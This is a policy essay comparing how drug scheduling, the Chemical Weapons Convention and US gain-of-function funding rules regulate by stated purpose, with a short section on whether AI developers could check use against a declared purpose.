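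The government announced a ban later that month, and nitrous oxide became a Class C drug on 8 November 2023. The Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, stressed antisocial behaviour and the canisters left in parks and streets. Ministers also cited nerve damage, drug-driving and the gas's popularity among people aged 16 to 24.

These reasons are mostly about harm, but not only the harm the gas does to its user. The council also has to consider whether misuse causes a social problem, so nuisance was already within its remit. Ministers gave more weight to nuisance than the council did, and less to the drawbacks of criminal penalties.

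The new rules depend on purpose. A baker can keep a box of gas chargers for whipping cream without a licence, but she commits an offence if she intends to inhale the gas for fun. The chemical and packaging are the same either way, so a police officer needs evidence of her intention.

The same advice from the US Secretary of Health would have stopped the Attorney General from permanently controlling the drug. Braverman only had to consult the council and win two votes in Parliament. This gave elected politicians the final say on a question of values, but it also let them overrule the council on the size of the harm without producing better evidence.

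### "Medical and scientific purposes"

Britain and the United States are parties to the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 UN treaty. Subject to the convention's other provisions, Article 4 requires governments to limit the production, trade, use and possession of the drugs it covers "exclusively to medical and scientific purposes".

The convention does not define these purposes, so each government interprets them first. British doctors with a special licence can prescribe heroin to treat heroin addiction, but American doctors cannot prescribe it at all. According to the UN's official commentary, the meaning of "medical purposes" can change as medicine develops, and governments may take traditional systems of medicine into account.

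The World Health Organization recommends which drugs the convention should cover. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, accepts or rejects each recommendation. In December 2020 it voted by 27 to 25, with one abstention, to take cannabis off the convention's strictest list, though cannabis remained under international control. The International Narcotics Control Board monitors compliance, and has said that legal sales of recreational cannabis breach the convention. Canada legalised them in 2018 anyway. One state could take another to the International Court of Justice over the meaning of "medical and scientific purposes", but none appears to have done so.

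A later treaty, the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, covers drugs such as LSD. When the Commission considers changing the controls on one of these drugs, US law makes the Secretary of Health's recommendation "binding on the representative of the United States".

### Cannabis and the limits of binding advice

Congress put cannabis in Schedule I in 1970. In August 2023 the health department recommended moving it to Schedule III, alongside ketamine and anabolic steroids. The move would make research easier but would not legalise recreational use.

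The health department's recommendation depended on finding that cannabis had a "currently accepted medical use". The DEA had long used a five-part test, which required adequate safety studies and well-controlled trials showing that a drug works. The health department used a new two-part test. The first part required licensed practitioners to have widespread experience of using the drug under state programmes, and the second required credible scientific support for at least one of those uses.

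The new test gave states and doctors a large influence over what looks like a federal scientific finding. Once enough states had let doctors recommend cannabis, the doctors' practice counted as evidence that the medical profession accepted it. Looking at practice is a sensible way to find out what doctors accept, but it provides weaker evidence that the treatment works.

Opponents of rescheduling cannabis say the health department changed the test midway through its review. MMJ International Holdings' *DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Closes With Government Not Meeting Its Burden* (2026) reports testimony from Dominic Chiapperino, who heads the FDA's controlled-substance staff, that cannabis "would not have passed" the older test. MMJ is developing cannabis-based medicines through the slower FDA process, so it has a commercial interest in keeping the standard high. If MMJ describes the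 testimony accurately, whoever chose the test largely determined the result.

In April 2024 the Justice Department's legal office approved the two-part test and called the DEA's older approach too narrow. It also concluded that the health department's scientific and medical findings bind the Attorney General only until formal rulemaking begins. After that, the DEA must give them "significant deference" but can consider the evidence from a hearing. The Biden administration formally proposed the move to Schedule III the next month, and the hearing then stalled.

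On 18 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to finish rescheduling cannabis. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Secretary of Health, stood beside him and called the evidence "anecdotal" and "hypothetical", according to the official transcript quoted in MMJ International Holdings' *Kennedy's Own Words Raise Questions About DOJ's Marijuana Rescheduling Order* (2026). Kennedy argued that rescheduling would finally allow proper studies. That may be a good reason to change the law, but it does not show that cannabis has an accepted medical use.

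On 28 April 2026 the government immediately moved some marijuana to Schedule III. According to the National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026), the change covered FDA-approved products containing marijuana and marijuana subject to a state medical licence. Recreational marijuana stayed in Schedule I. Because the schedule now depended on approval or licensing, two chemically identical buds from the same plant could be in different schedules.

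MMJ also objects that the April order bypassed the formal hearing. The Act normally requires the Attorney General to offer one before rescheduling a drug, so the government probably needs the Act's treaty exception. But in 1977 the federal appeals court in Washington read that exception narrowly. It held that a treaty sets only a minimum level of control, and that the health department's findings still count in choosing anything stricter.

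The 1961 convention creates another problem because it requires prescriptions for the drugs it covers. MMJ International Holdings' *DOJ Tells Federal Appeals Court That State Marijuana Operators Violated Federal Law* (2026) points out that the Justice Department cited this requirement in court in November, although the April order accepts a state "certification or other document" instead of a prescription.

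Derek Julius, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, held a hearing on whether to move the rest of the marijuana market to a looser schedule. The DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) lists transcripts for 11 days of evidence. The DEA was now defending looser rules after resisting them for decades. Hasse (2026), in *Marijuana Rescheduling*, an article for the cannabis magazine High Times, notes that the government mentioned the DEA's own pharmacologist once in its 50-page closing brief, while the opponents cited her 25 times in theirs.

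On 23 September the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on drug scheduling. It found that the DEA's final decisions had matched the health department's recommendations in all 84 applicable cases it reviewed, according to Mondaq's *"Marijuana" Rescheduling Delayed, Again* (2026). The auditors also found gaps in the DEA's procedures, and that the FDA had no written policy for how its staff should evaluate drugs for scheduling, including how to judge their potential for abuse.

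A record of 84 out of 84 suggests that the findings are close to binding in practice. It doesn't show that the science is independent of politics, because the Secretary and the Attorney General both work for the president. When a president has publicly chosen the result, the two departments can agree without either having persuaded the other. The lack of written procedures makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether this has happened.

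Julius paused the case to consider the auditors' report. In October he refused to reopen the hearing for more testimony but allowed further written arguments (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*). The parties had filed the last of these by 6 November (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). Julius does not appear to have issued his recommendation by early December.

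Opponents of the April order have asked the appeals court in Washington to reverse it, arguing that the unlawful process behind it makes it invalid (Reisman, *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*, 2026). Under the schedule proposed in October, final briefs would be due on 19 February 2027 (Legal 500, *The Week In Weed*, 2026). In late October the DEA issued guidance that made things harder for businesses selling both medical and recreational cannabis. Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the agency wants a separate federal programme for recreational sales.

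Once Julius makes his recommendation, the parties can object and the DEA's administrator will review it. If the administrator leaves recreational cannabis in Schedule I despite the health department's findings, a court may have to decide how much "significant deference" requires.

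## Toxic chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers every toxic chemical, including those nobody has made yet, whereas the 1961 drugs treaty covers only the substances on its lists. The governments that negotiated the convention wrote the permitted purposes into it, and a toxic chemical legally becomes a weapon when someone intends it for any other purpose. Each of the 193 member states decides who on its territory may work with the most dangerous chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check what the states report.

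### The general purpose criterion

Article II, as published on the OPCW website, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals by interfering chemically with how their bodies work. All such chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the types and quantities must be "consistent with such purposes". Diplomats call this test the general purpose criterion.

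Paragraph 9 of the article lists the purposes that the treaty does not prohibit:

- "Industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes"
- "Protective purposes", meaning those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals" or chemical weapons
- "Military purposes not connected with the use of chemical weapons", if they do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare
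- "Law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes"

A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect a city's drinking water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army loads it into shells to gas enemy soldiers. The Convention also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with a permitted purpose, which makes it harder to claim one falsely. A hotel could plausibly say it needs a few drums of chlorine for its swimming pool, but not 40 tonnes.

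The treaty also lets police use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The gas affects the eyes the same way in both cases, so a toxicologist could not derive this rule from the chemistry.

Because the criterion applies to purposes, states do not have to update it whenever someone invents a new chemical. In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012), the board said it had too little published research to assess Novichoks, a reported new class of nerve agents, but thought the criterion covered every chemical that might be used as a weapon. States added Novichoks to the treaty's lists of chemicals only in 2019, in what the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) describes as the first amendment to those lists.

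Under the Convention, a peaceful use of a toxic chemical does not have to be worthwhile, as long as nobody intends to poison anyone. Companies may therefore make botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest poisons known, to smooth wrinkles. British law, by contrast, would not let a scientist use a human embryo for a cosmetic purpose.

### Schedule 1

The Convention sorts some chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which determine how closely governments and the OPCW must watch them. Schedule 1, the strictest, includes nerve agents and blister agents such as mustard gas, which have very few peaceful uses.

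Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, limits states' use of Schedule 1 chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The list omits farming, general industry and policing, so a government could not license a Schedule 1 chemical as a pesticide even if it could be sprayed safely.

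A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of these chemicals in total and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. It must also be able to justify the types and quantities for the permitted purposes. Further limits depend on where production takes place:

| Place of production | Purposes | Limit per year | Government approval and OPCW inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per state | All four | The state's 1-tonne limit | Yes |
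| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | Not required by the treaty |

If a university laboratory wants to make 60 g of a nitrogen mustard, a blister agent that doctors have also used against cancer, for research on a new treatment, the treaty requires no declaration or inspection. If the laboratory wants to make 4 kg the next year, the government must approve the facility, agree inspection procedures with the OPCW, and send it a detailed technical description at least 180 days before production starts. At least 90 days before each new year, the government must declare how much the laboratory expects to make and for what purpose. Within 90 days of the year's end, it must report how much the laboratory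 made and used.

If the laboratory wants 12 kg, it cannot make that much itself, because the limit is 10 kg. The state's single small-scale facility could make it, in reaction vessels of no more than 100 litres, but only if the 12 kg would not take the state over its overall limit for Schedule 1 chemicals. A state that already held 990 kg would have to use up or destroy some first.

The exemption for small quantities depends on purpose as well as amount. If the laboratory wanted the original 60 g for testing gas masks, the exemption would not apply, because it does not cover protective work. One of the two facilities approved for such work would have to make the chemical.

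The treaty leaves the choice of licence holders to each government. In 2025 the British government licensed 11 organisations to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, and allowed two of them to produce the chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Britain's single small-scale facility is at Porton Down, a government defence laboratory. Australia's 1994 Act allows officials to revoke a facility's permit and provides for a review of decisions.

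Few countries need such facilities. By the end of March 2026, 24 states had declared planned activities at Schedule 1 facilities for the year, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

### The Scientific Advisory Board

The OPCW's Director-General set up the Scientific Advisory Board under Article VIII of the Convention to advise member states on science and technology. The states make the decisions at an annual conference, where each has one vote.

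The board has the most influence on narrow technical questions. In 2014, at the Director-General's request, it considered 59 chemicals and found that 17 met the treaty's definition of a riot control agent. The definition requires the effects to disappear soon after exposure ends. States have used the list of 17 as a reference when declaring which of these chemicals they hold.

But states can ignore the board's advice for a long time. In 1998 the board advised them to treat a scheduled chemical and its salts (forms made by reacting it with an acid) alike, and it was still repeating this advice 20 years later in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018). In the same report, the board warned that AI could help people find out how to make toxic chemicals. It later suggested that the OPCW's staff bring in AI specialists, perhaps on short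 secondments (OPCW, 2024).

### From the Moscow theatre to the 2021 decision

In October 2002, armed attackers held an audience hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka Theatre. Russian special forces ended the siege by filling the building with an aerosol meant to knock everyone out. The chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*.

*Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (Timperley, 2017) identifies the chemicals as carfentanil and remifentanil, two relatives of the painkiller fentanyl. They act on the brain and spinal cord, so they are not riot control agents. But the Convention permits "law enforcement *including* domestic riot control", which suggests that police may sometimes use other chemicals. In 2009 the Director-General told member states that the Convention might be ambiguous on such matters, "perhaps purposely".

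Dando (2020) warned that this could let police use very dangerous chemicals and hinder efforts to stop chemical weapons from returning. The International Committee of the Red Cross had expressed alarm about police and military interest in such chemicals as early as 2003.

In 2003 the board thought it unlikely that anyone would find one of these chemicals with a sufficient safety margin. By 2010 it was considering research on them since the 1950s, which had produced no chemical that could incapacitate people almost instantly, for several hours, without risk to their health. The 2018 report gives three reasons why a drug that is safe in hospital can have a "very low safety margin" as an aerosol: it spreads unevenly, people respond differently, and police need it to work fast. Nobody could adjust the dose for each person in a theatre audience, as an anaesthetist can for each patient.

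A simple model in *Beware the Sirens Song* (2016) shows how even an exceptionally safe drug could kill people. Suppose a dose of 1 unit incapacitates half the people exposed to it, and a dose of 1,000 units kills half. At a dose of *A* units, the model gives these shares:

- incapacitated: 1 / (1 + 1/*A*)
- killed: 1 / (1 + 1,000/*A*)

Police want to incapacitate nearly everyone, because one gunman left awake could start shooting hostages. To incapacitate 99%, they would need a dose of 99 units, which would kill about 9%. This result depends heavily on the shape of the curves, and far fewer people would die if sensitivity to the drug varied less than in the model. But everyone in the model gets the same dose, whereas people near the vents would breathe in more.

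The board's reports say that the margin can be very low and that nobody has found a suitable chemical, but they do not say that safe dosing by aerosol is impossible. Timperley, who chaired the board, went further in his 2017 presentation and said that the dose "cannot be controlled in aerosol form". Either way, states had enough evidence to conclude that police could not use any known chemical this way without endangering the people they were trying to save.

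States still had to judge how many deaths were acceptable in a rescue. A government might accept that a gas would kill 9% of the hostages and use it anyway if it believed the attackers were about to blow up the building. A chemist can estimate the deaths but cannot make that judgement. The board seems to have understood this, since it wrote in 2018 that the technical discussion was exhausted and that the issue was "now in the policy domain".

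Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the campaign to ban the aerosolised use of central nervous system-acting chemicals in law enforcement. The OPCW's Executive Council recommended a ban in March 2021 (OPCW, 2021), and the conference of member states adopted it on 1 December by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares such use "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It does not affect other permitted uses, so a surgeon can still give a patient fentanyl.

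The sponsors had another reason besides the danger to hostages. According to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, the US State Department said countries could no longer hide work on offensive weapons "under the guise" of law enforcement. The *Condition 10(C) Report*, a US government report on compliance with the treaty, says the effort was partly a response to concerns about Iran and Russia. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) presents the vote as a way to strengthen the ban on chemical weapons, which had come under pressure.

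China and Russia voted against the decision. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, said it contradicted the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields (TASS). Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, accused the US of "pushing through" its approach and said the ban did not fit the treaty's subject and purpose (TASS).

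The complaint about 10,000 substances is weak, because the decision affects only police who want to spray them. The general purpose criterion also works without a list for every other toxic chemical. Shulgin's legal complaint is more serious. A single vote against a formal amendment can block it, so the sponsors could not have changed the treaty's text over Russia's objection. Instead, they called the decision an "understanding" of the existing text. The sponsors could reply that the treaty already requires the type of chemical to be consistent with the purpose, and that a gas likely to kill hostages is poorly suited to rescuing them.

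According to its text, the decision is based on the current state of science, and it includes a request that the board keep reviewing the subject. In 2025 the board recommended considering a workshop on it before the next major review of the treaty (OPCW, 2025). If someone invented a safe knockout gas, the argument about hostages would be much weaker. But the fear of disguised weapons programmes would remain and might grow, because armies would want the gas too.

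### How inspectors check a purpose

Inspectors can compare a chemist's stated purpose with the chemicals in the laboratory, since they cannot observe intent directly. At approved facilities other than the single small-scale facility, they check that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals or diverting declared ones, and that the quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose".

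The laboratory that declared 4 kg of nitrogen mustard for cancer research should have records that account for all of it. If it has used 200 g and kept the other 3.8 kg in a locked store, it will have to explain why it made so much. The research may have stalled, or someone may have wanted the chemical for something else. The figures alone do not prove a crime, but they are a reason for the inspector to look further.

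At the single small-scale facility, inspectors have the narrower aim of checking that the state has declared its quantities correctly and, in particular, stayed within 1 tonne. They have visited the British facility every other year since 2015.

The system works best against a state that wants an arsenal, because armies need chemicals in bulk. It is much less useful against a murderer, since far less than 100 g of a nerve agent can kill many people. A quantity limit would also be less effective at controlling research on dangerous pathogens, because they can multiply after an inspection.

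Inspectors also depend on states to report on time. Of the 90 states that eventually declared relevant activities for 2024, 21 missed the deadline, according to OPCW figures. Although the general purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical, routine inspections focus on the listed ones. In 2012 the board called it a weakness that inspection teams could not identify unlisted toxic chemicals without sending samples to an outside laboratory.

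### Could AI access have a similar check?

Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to publish a comparable measure of how much access a stated purpose requires. They could probably adapt the treaty's test for types more easily than its test for quantities.

A security firm that wants to test a hospital's network could declare in advance which systems it will attack and what software they run, and a reviewer could compare that declaration with the firm's requests to the model. A request for an exploit against a bank's payment system would stand out much as an undeclared nerve agent would in a cancer laboratory. This check would raise some false alarms, because testers often discover software the client had forgotten about, but the firm could explain those cases.

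Quantity is a much poorer guide to how someone is using an AI model than to how they are using a chemical. If a chemist has used 3 kg of a 4 kg batch, an inspector can weigh the remaining 1 kg. An exploit can be reused, and one copy could be enough to break into a thousand hospitals. A criminal might therefore need only one answer from the model, while an honest firm might need hundreds. A sudden rise in requests could reveal a stolen account, but a low number would not show that the user was harmless.

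Existing limits on AI measure other things. Anthropic's 75-person cap on Red Team Access limits how many users could leak an exploit, but it doesn't show what they do with it. The computing thresholds in the EU AI Act and the American bills are more like the treaty's schedules, because they identify which models to watch.

Checking use against a stated purpose would be even harder in biology. A virologist could submit a research plan, and a reviewer could look for questions unrelated to it. But a malicious researcher could choose a plan that made the dangerous questions look relevant, and the developer would have no stock of material to weigh.

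OPCW inspectors work for neither the laboratory nor the government that licensed it, whereas AI developers review their own customers' requests. An outside auditor could compare a sample of stored requests with the purposes customers had declared, if the developer kept the records and customers accepted that the auditor might read about security flaws in their networks.

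## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The United States controls its riskiest research on pathogens mainly by deciding which experiments to fund. Scientists can often do the same work with private money, but for a laboratory that depends on federal grants, being refused one has much the same effect as being refused a licence. In 2017 the US health department adopted criteria for these decisions that included an explicit ethical test. The policy now in force, dated July 2026, bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and contains no explicit ethical test.

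### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to know whether that could change, and which mutations in wild viruses should worry health officials.

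Both teams sent papers to journals, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee of outside experts, whether the journals should print them. In December 2011 the board advised publishing the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

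All 18 members had read the same paper by Fouchier, so they were probably divided over how much risk to accept in return for earlier warning of a pandemic, a question that virology cannot settle. Their advice was not binding, and it came after researchers had made the viruses with partial funding from the US government.

Concern grew in 2014, when government laboratories had serious lapses. The Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes two of them. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. Researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room.

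That autumn the government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread. The pause affected 21 projects. In 2016 NSABB advised the government to give a small class of such experiments an extra review before funding them, and to find a way to oversee those experiments regardless of who funded them.

### An ethical test for grants

The White House science office set out criteria for the extra review in guidance that OSTP (2017) published in January. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put them into effect that December, and the funding pause ended. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) divides the work as follows:

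1. Scientific reviewers judge whether the proposal is good science.
2. The agency that would pay for it, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), decides whether the work is "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, the agency must refer the proposal to HHS.
3. A group at HHS from several disciplines, including law and ethics, reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation.
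4. The funding agency decides, and does not have to follow the recommendation.

A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread easily and uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. It counts as "enhanced" if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. The framework doesn't cover viruses found in nature, however dangerous, or surveillance and the routine work of making vaccines.

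The HHS group applies eight criteria and must recommend against any proposal that fails one. Most are technical, such as whether the science is sound, whether the laboratory can work safely, and whether a safer method could answer the question equally well. The third criterion is whether the potential benefits to society justify the risks. The eighth is whether the research is "ethically justifiable", and here the group should consider values such as avoiding harm, doing good, justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom and responsible stewardship.

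The eighth criterion could lead to a different decision from the third. Suppose an experiment would probably save lives overall, but the laboratory is in a poor city whose residents would be the first to suffer from a leak and could not afford the resulting vaccine. The group could find this arrangement unjust even if the benefits to society justified the risks. But the framework doesn't explain how to weigh one value against another, and scientific freedom will often be a reason to allow an experiment when the duty to avoid harm is a reason not to.

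The test also applied only to research on enhanced pathogens, so the group never had the chance to refuse a harmless experiment as morally wrong.

### Three proposals in five years

By September 2022 HHS had reviewed three proposals, all about influenza and all referred by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funds most of this work. NIH had first funded two of them in 2013, and the 2014 pause had stopped both. NIH let them continue after HHS reviewed them in 2018.

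The group found the third proposal acceptable with extra safety measures, so it rejected none of the three on ethical or any other grounds. NIH funded the third proposal only after the researchers changed their methods so that they no longer needed an enhanced pathogen.

So few reviews might mean that few scientists wanted to do such experiments, or that agencies were not referring them. GAO could not rule out the second explanation because HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials thought the wording was clear enough, but the allergy institute had told its staff in its own written guidance to refer a proposal when in doubt.

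GAO also criticised the secrecy of the reviews. HHS did not publish the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria, so GAO could not judge whether the group had the right expertise. HHS replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research. Those threats justify withholding the reviewers' names but not their reasoning, and the same distinction applies to OpenAI's unnamed Astra testers.

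The secrecy mattered most for the ethical criterion. An outsider can partly judge a laboratory's safety from its record, but nobody outside HHS could find out what the group thought justice required. In Britain, by contrast, anyone can read the minutes in which four named HFEA members approved the editing of human embryos.

### From review to prohibition

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that merged these reviews with older rules on "dual use research of concern", research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. Universities had a year to prepare. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before that date.

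Trump's 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain of function means giving an organism new or stronger abilities. In the order, Trump accuses the Biden administration of allowing such work with too little oversight. He gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but OSTP took more than 14 months.

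The result was the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it to resist treatment or escape detection
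- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The definition is broad enough to include a surge in hospital admissions, losses in farm trade, and combined damage to industries such as tourism, hunting and fishing. The 2017 framework dealt only with human pandemics, so an experiment on a wheat fungus could now fall under the ban, though it would never have gone to the old HHS group.

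In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the policy and reads it as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The policy also covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use.

Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes can still be funded after a review. The policy is a little clearer here than the 2017 framework was. An outcome counts as potential if scientists in the field would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it possible but highly unlikely. However, the policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates a banned experiment from one that needs a review.

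The policy is also unclear about whether benefits count. Its opening paragraph says that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition tells readers to weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the harm. A vaccine developer could use the footnote to argue that a risky experiment falls outside the definition, and a cautious official could reject that argument by citing the opening paragraph.

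### Who defines dangerous research now

Scientists apply the definition that OSTP wrote. A researcher applying for a grant must first declare in writing whether the project meets it. If the project might meet it, a committee at the researcher's institution, with at least five members who know the science, helps analyse the risks and benefits. An "independent third-party review body" then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days.

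| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who first identifies a risky project | Funding agency | The researcher; the institution and the agency then check |
| Who reviews it | HHS group whose members HHS did not name | One review body for the whole government, with named members |
| Who decides | Funding agency | Funding agency, which may not fund the banned class |
| How benefits count | Case by case | Case by case for potential risks; uncertain for the banned class |
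| Place of ethics | One of eight criteria | One of the reviewers' fields of expertise |

The policy drops the ethical criterion and mentions ethics only in a long list of subjects that members of the review body should know, alongside cybersecurity and law enforcement. But the policy tells the body to write its own criteria, so the body could restore the ethical one. The agencies had until 18 October to set the body up, and it is unclear whether they had done so by early December. The suspension of potentially dangerous research under the 2025 order continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the reviews are in place.

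"Independent" may be too strong a word for this body. The funding agencies establish it, government officials sit on it with outside experts, and the Executive Office of the President makes the final decision on how agencies carry out the policy. The policy never mentions NSABB. However, the body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report its recommendations every year, which addresses part of GAO's complaint about secrecy.

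The ban rests on a value judgement that the evidence does not settle. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), published six months before the policy, found that experiments of this kind had taught scientists a good deal about how pathogens infect people and spread, but found no broad agreement on how far they had led directly to useful products. According to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, some of GAO's sources thought the work had helped with drugs and pandemic planning, while others thought it could do little or nothing to predict outbreaks or guide vaccine development. There was much wider agreement about the risks.

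Under the 2017 framework, reviewers had to decide for each project whether such uncertain benefits justified the danger. OSTP has now made that decision in advance for a whole class of research. The British Parliament made a similar decision when it limited embryo research to the first 14 days, but OSTP acted without a vote in Congress.

The ban does not cover research done only on computers, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. It therefore does not apply to a scientist who uses AI to design a pathogen until the plan includes making one. Until then, the main obstacle may be the AI developer's own biology filters.

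### A Dutch licence for a scientific paper

Dutch officials had meanwhile told Fouchier that sending his paper to *Science*, an American journal, would be an export of sensitive technology and that he needed a licence. European export rules exempt basic scientific research, which they define as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts and not primarily aimed at a practical goal.

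He first refused to apply for the licence, then gave in and received it. Without it, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). According to the article, export controls were the government's only means of assessing the risks in the manuscript. The US Commerce Department likewise resorted to export law against Anthropic in June 2026.

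The Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, as a matter of principle. In September 2013, judges in Haarlem ruled for the government, so the exemption for basic research did not protect the paper. The judges thought publishing it without a licence would have broken European rules on the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013).

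To justify a dangerous experiment, virologists have to stress its practical value, such as spotting the next pandemic early. But the more practical the aim sounds, the harder it is to claim the exemption for basic research. Whether work counts as basic research also has little to do with how dangerous it is, since a method for making a virus more transmissible is just as useful to an attacker if its inventor was only curious.

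In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the Haarlem ruling without deciding whether the exemption applied. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received one, so the judges found that there was no live dispute and that the lower court should not have taken the case. This left neither virologists nor the government with a precedent to rely on. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over the Anthropic order could end the same way.

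The dispute did lead to an advisory report by the Dutch academy of sciences on how to assess dual-use research. The report went to parliament in December 2013, according to a ministers' letter published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015).

### Can scientists police themselves?

Scientists initially acted faster than governments. In January 2012, a month after NSABB's first advice, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in these experiments, which lasted about a year. The US government began its own pause in October 2014, more than a year after the voluntary one ended. A voluntary pause is quick partly because it needs no legal authority, but for the same reason the researchers can end it whenever they like.

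Researchers also know things that no outside body can learn in time. A virus may change unexpectedly halfway through a project, and the researcher running the experiment will see it first. The 2026 policy depends on this, because it requires researchers whose work may have crossed into the banned class to stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

Such reports require trust, which the policy may not encourage. A researcher who fails to recognise an unexpected danger, even through an honest mistake, can lose current funding and up to five years of future grants. That should make people more careful, but it could also tempt someone who notices the problem a week late to say nothing. NIH seems to want local scientists to keep a large role in ordinary laboratory safety. Draft rules that NIH (2026) published in August would strengthen institutions' biosafety committees and reduce paperwork for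 low-risk work.

A researcher who declares a project dangerous may lose the grant, and colleagues on the institution's committee work for an employer that wants the money, so both have a conflict of interest. Under the 2017 framework, NIH was the main funder and also decided which projects to refer to HHS for review. GAO did not find that this dual role had corrupted any decision. It listed unclear referrals and secrecy as the framework's weaknesses, and noted that NIH used internal committees to keep the two roles separate. The 2026 policy adds an outside check by letting the review body audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous.

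Outside review has delayed some useful research, though it is hard to say by how much. The two flu projects that NIH approved in 2013 were not reviewed until 2018, mostly because the government spent three years deciding what the review should be. COVID-19 revealed a similar problem with the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to register before they handle certain pathogens. Officials told GAO that adding the new coronavirus to the list would have burdened the clinics and laboratories that were testing and treating patients.

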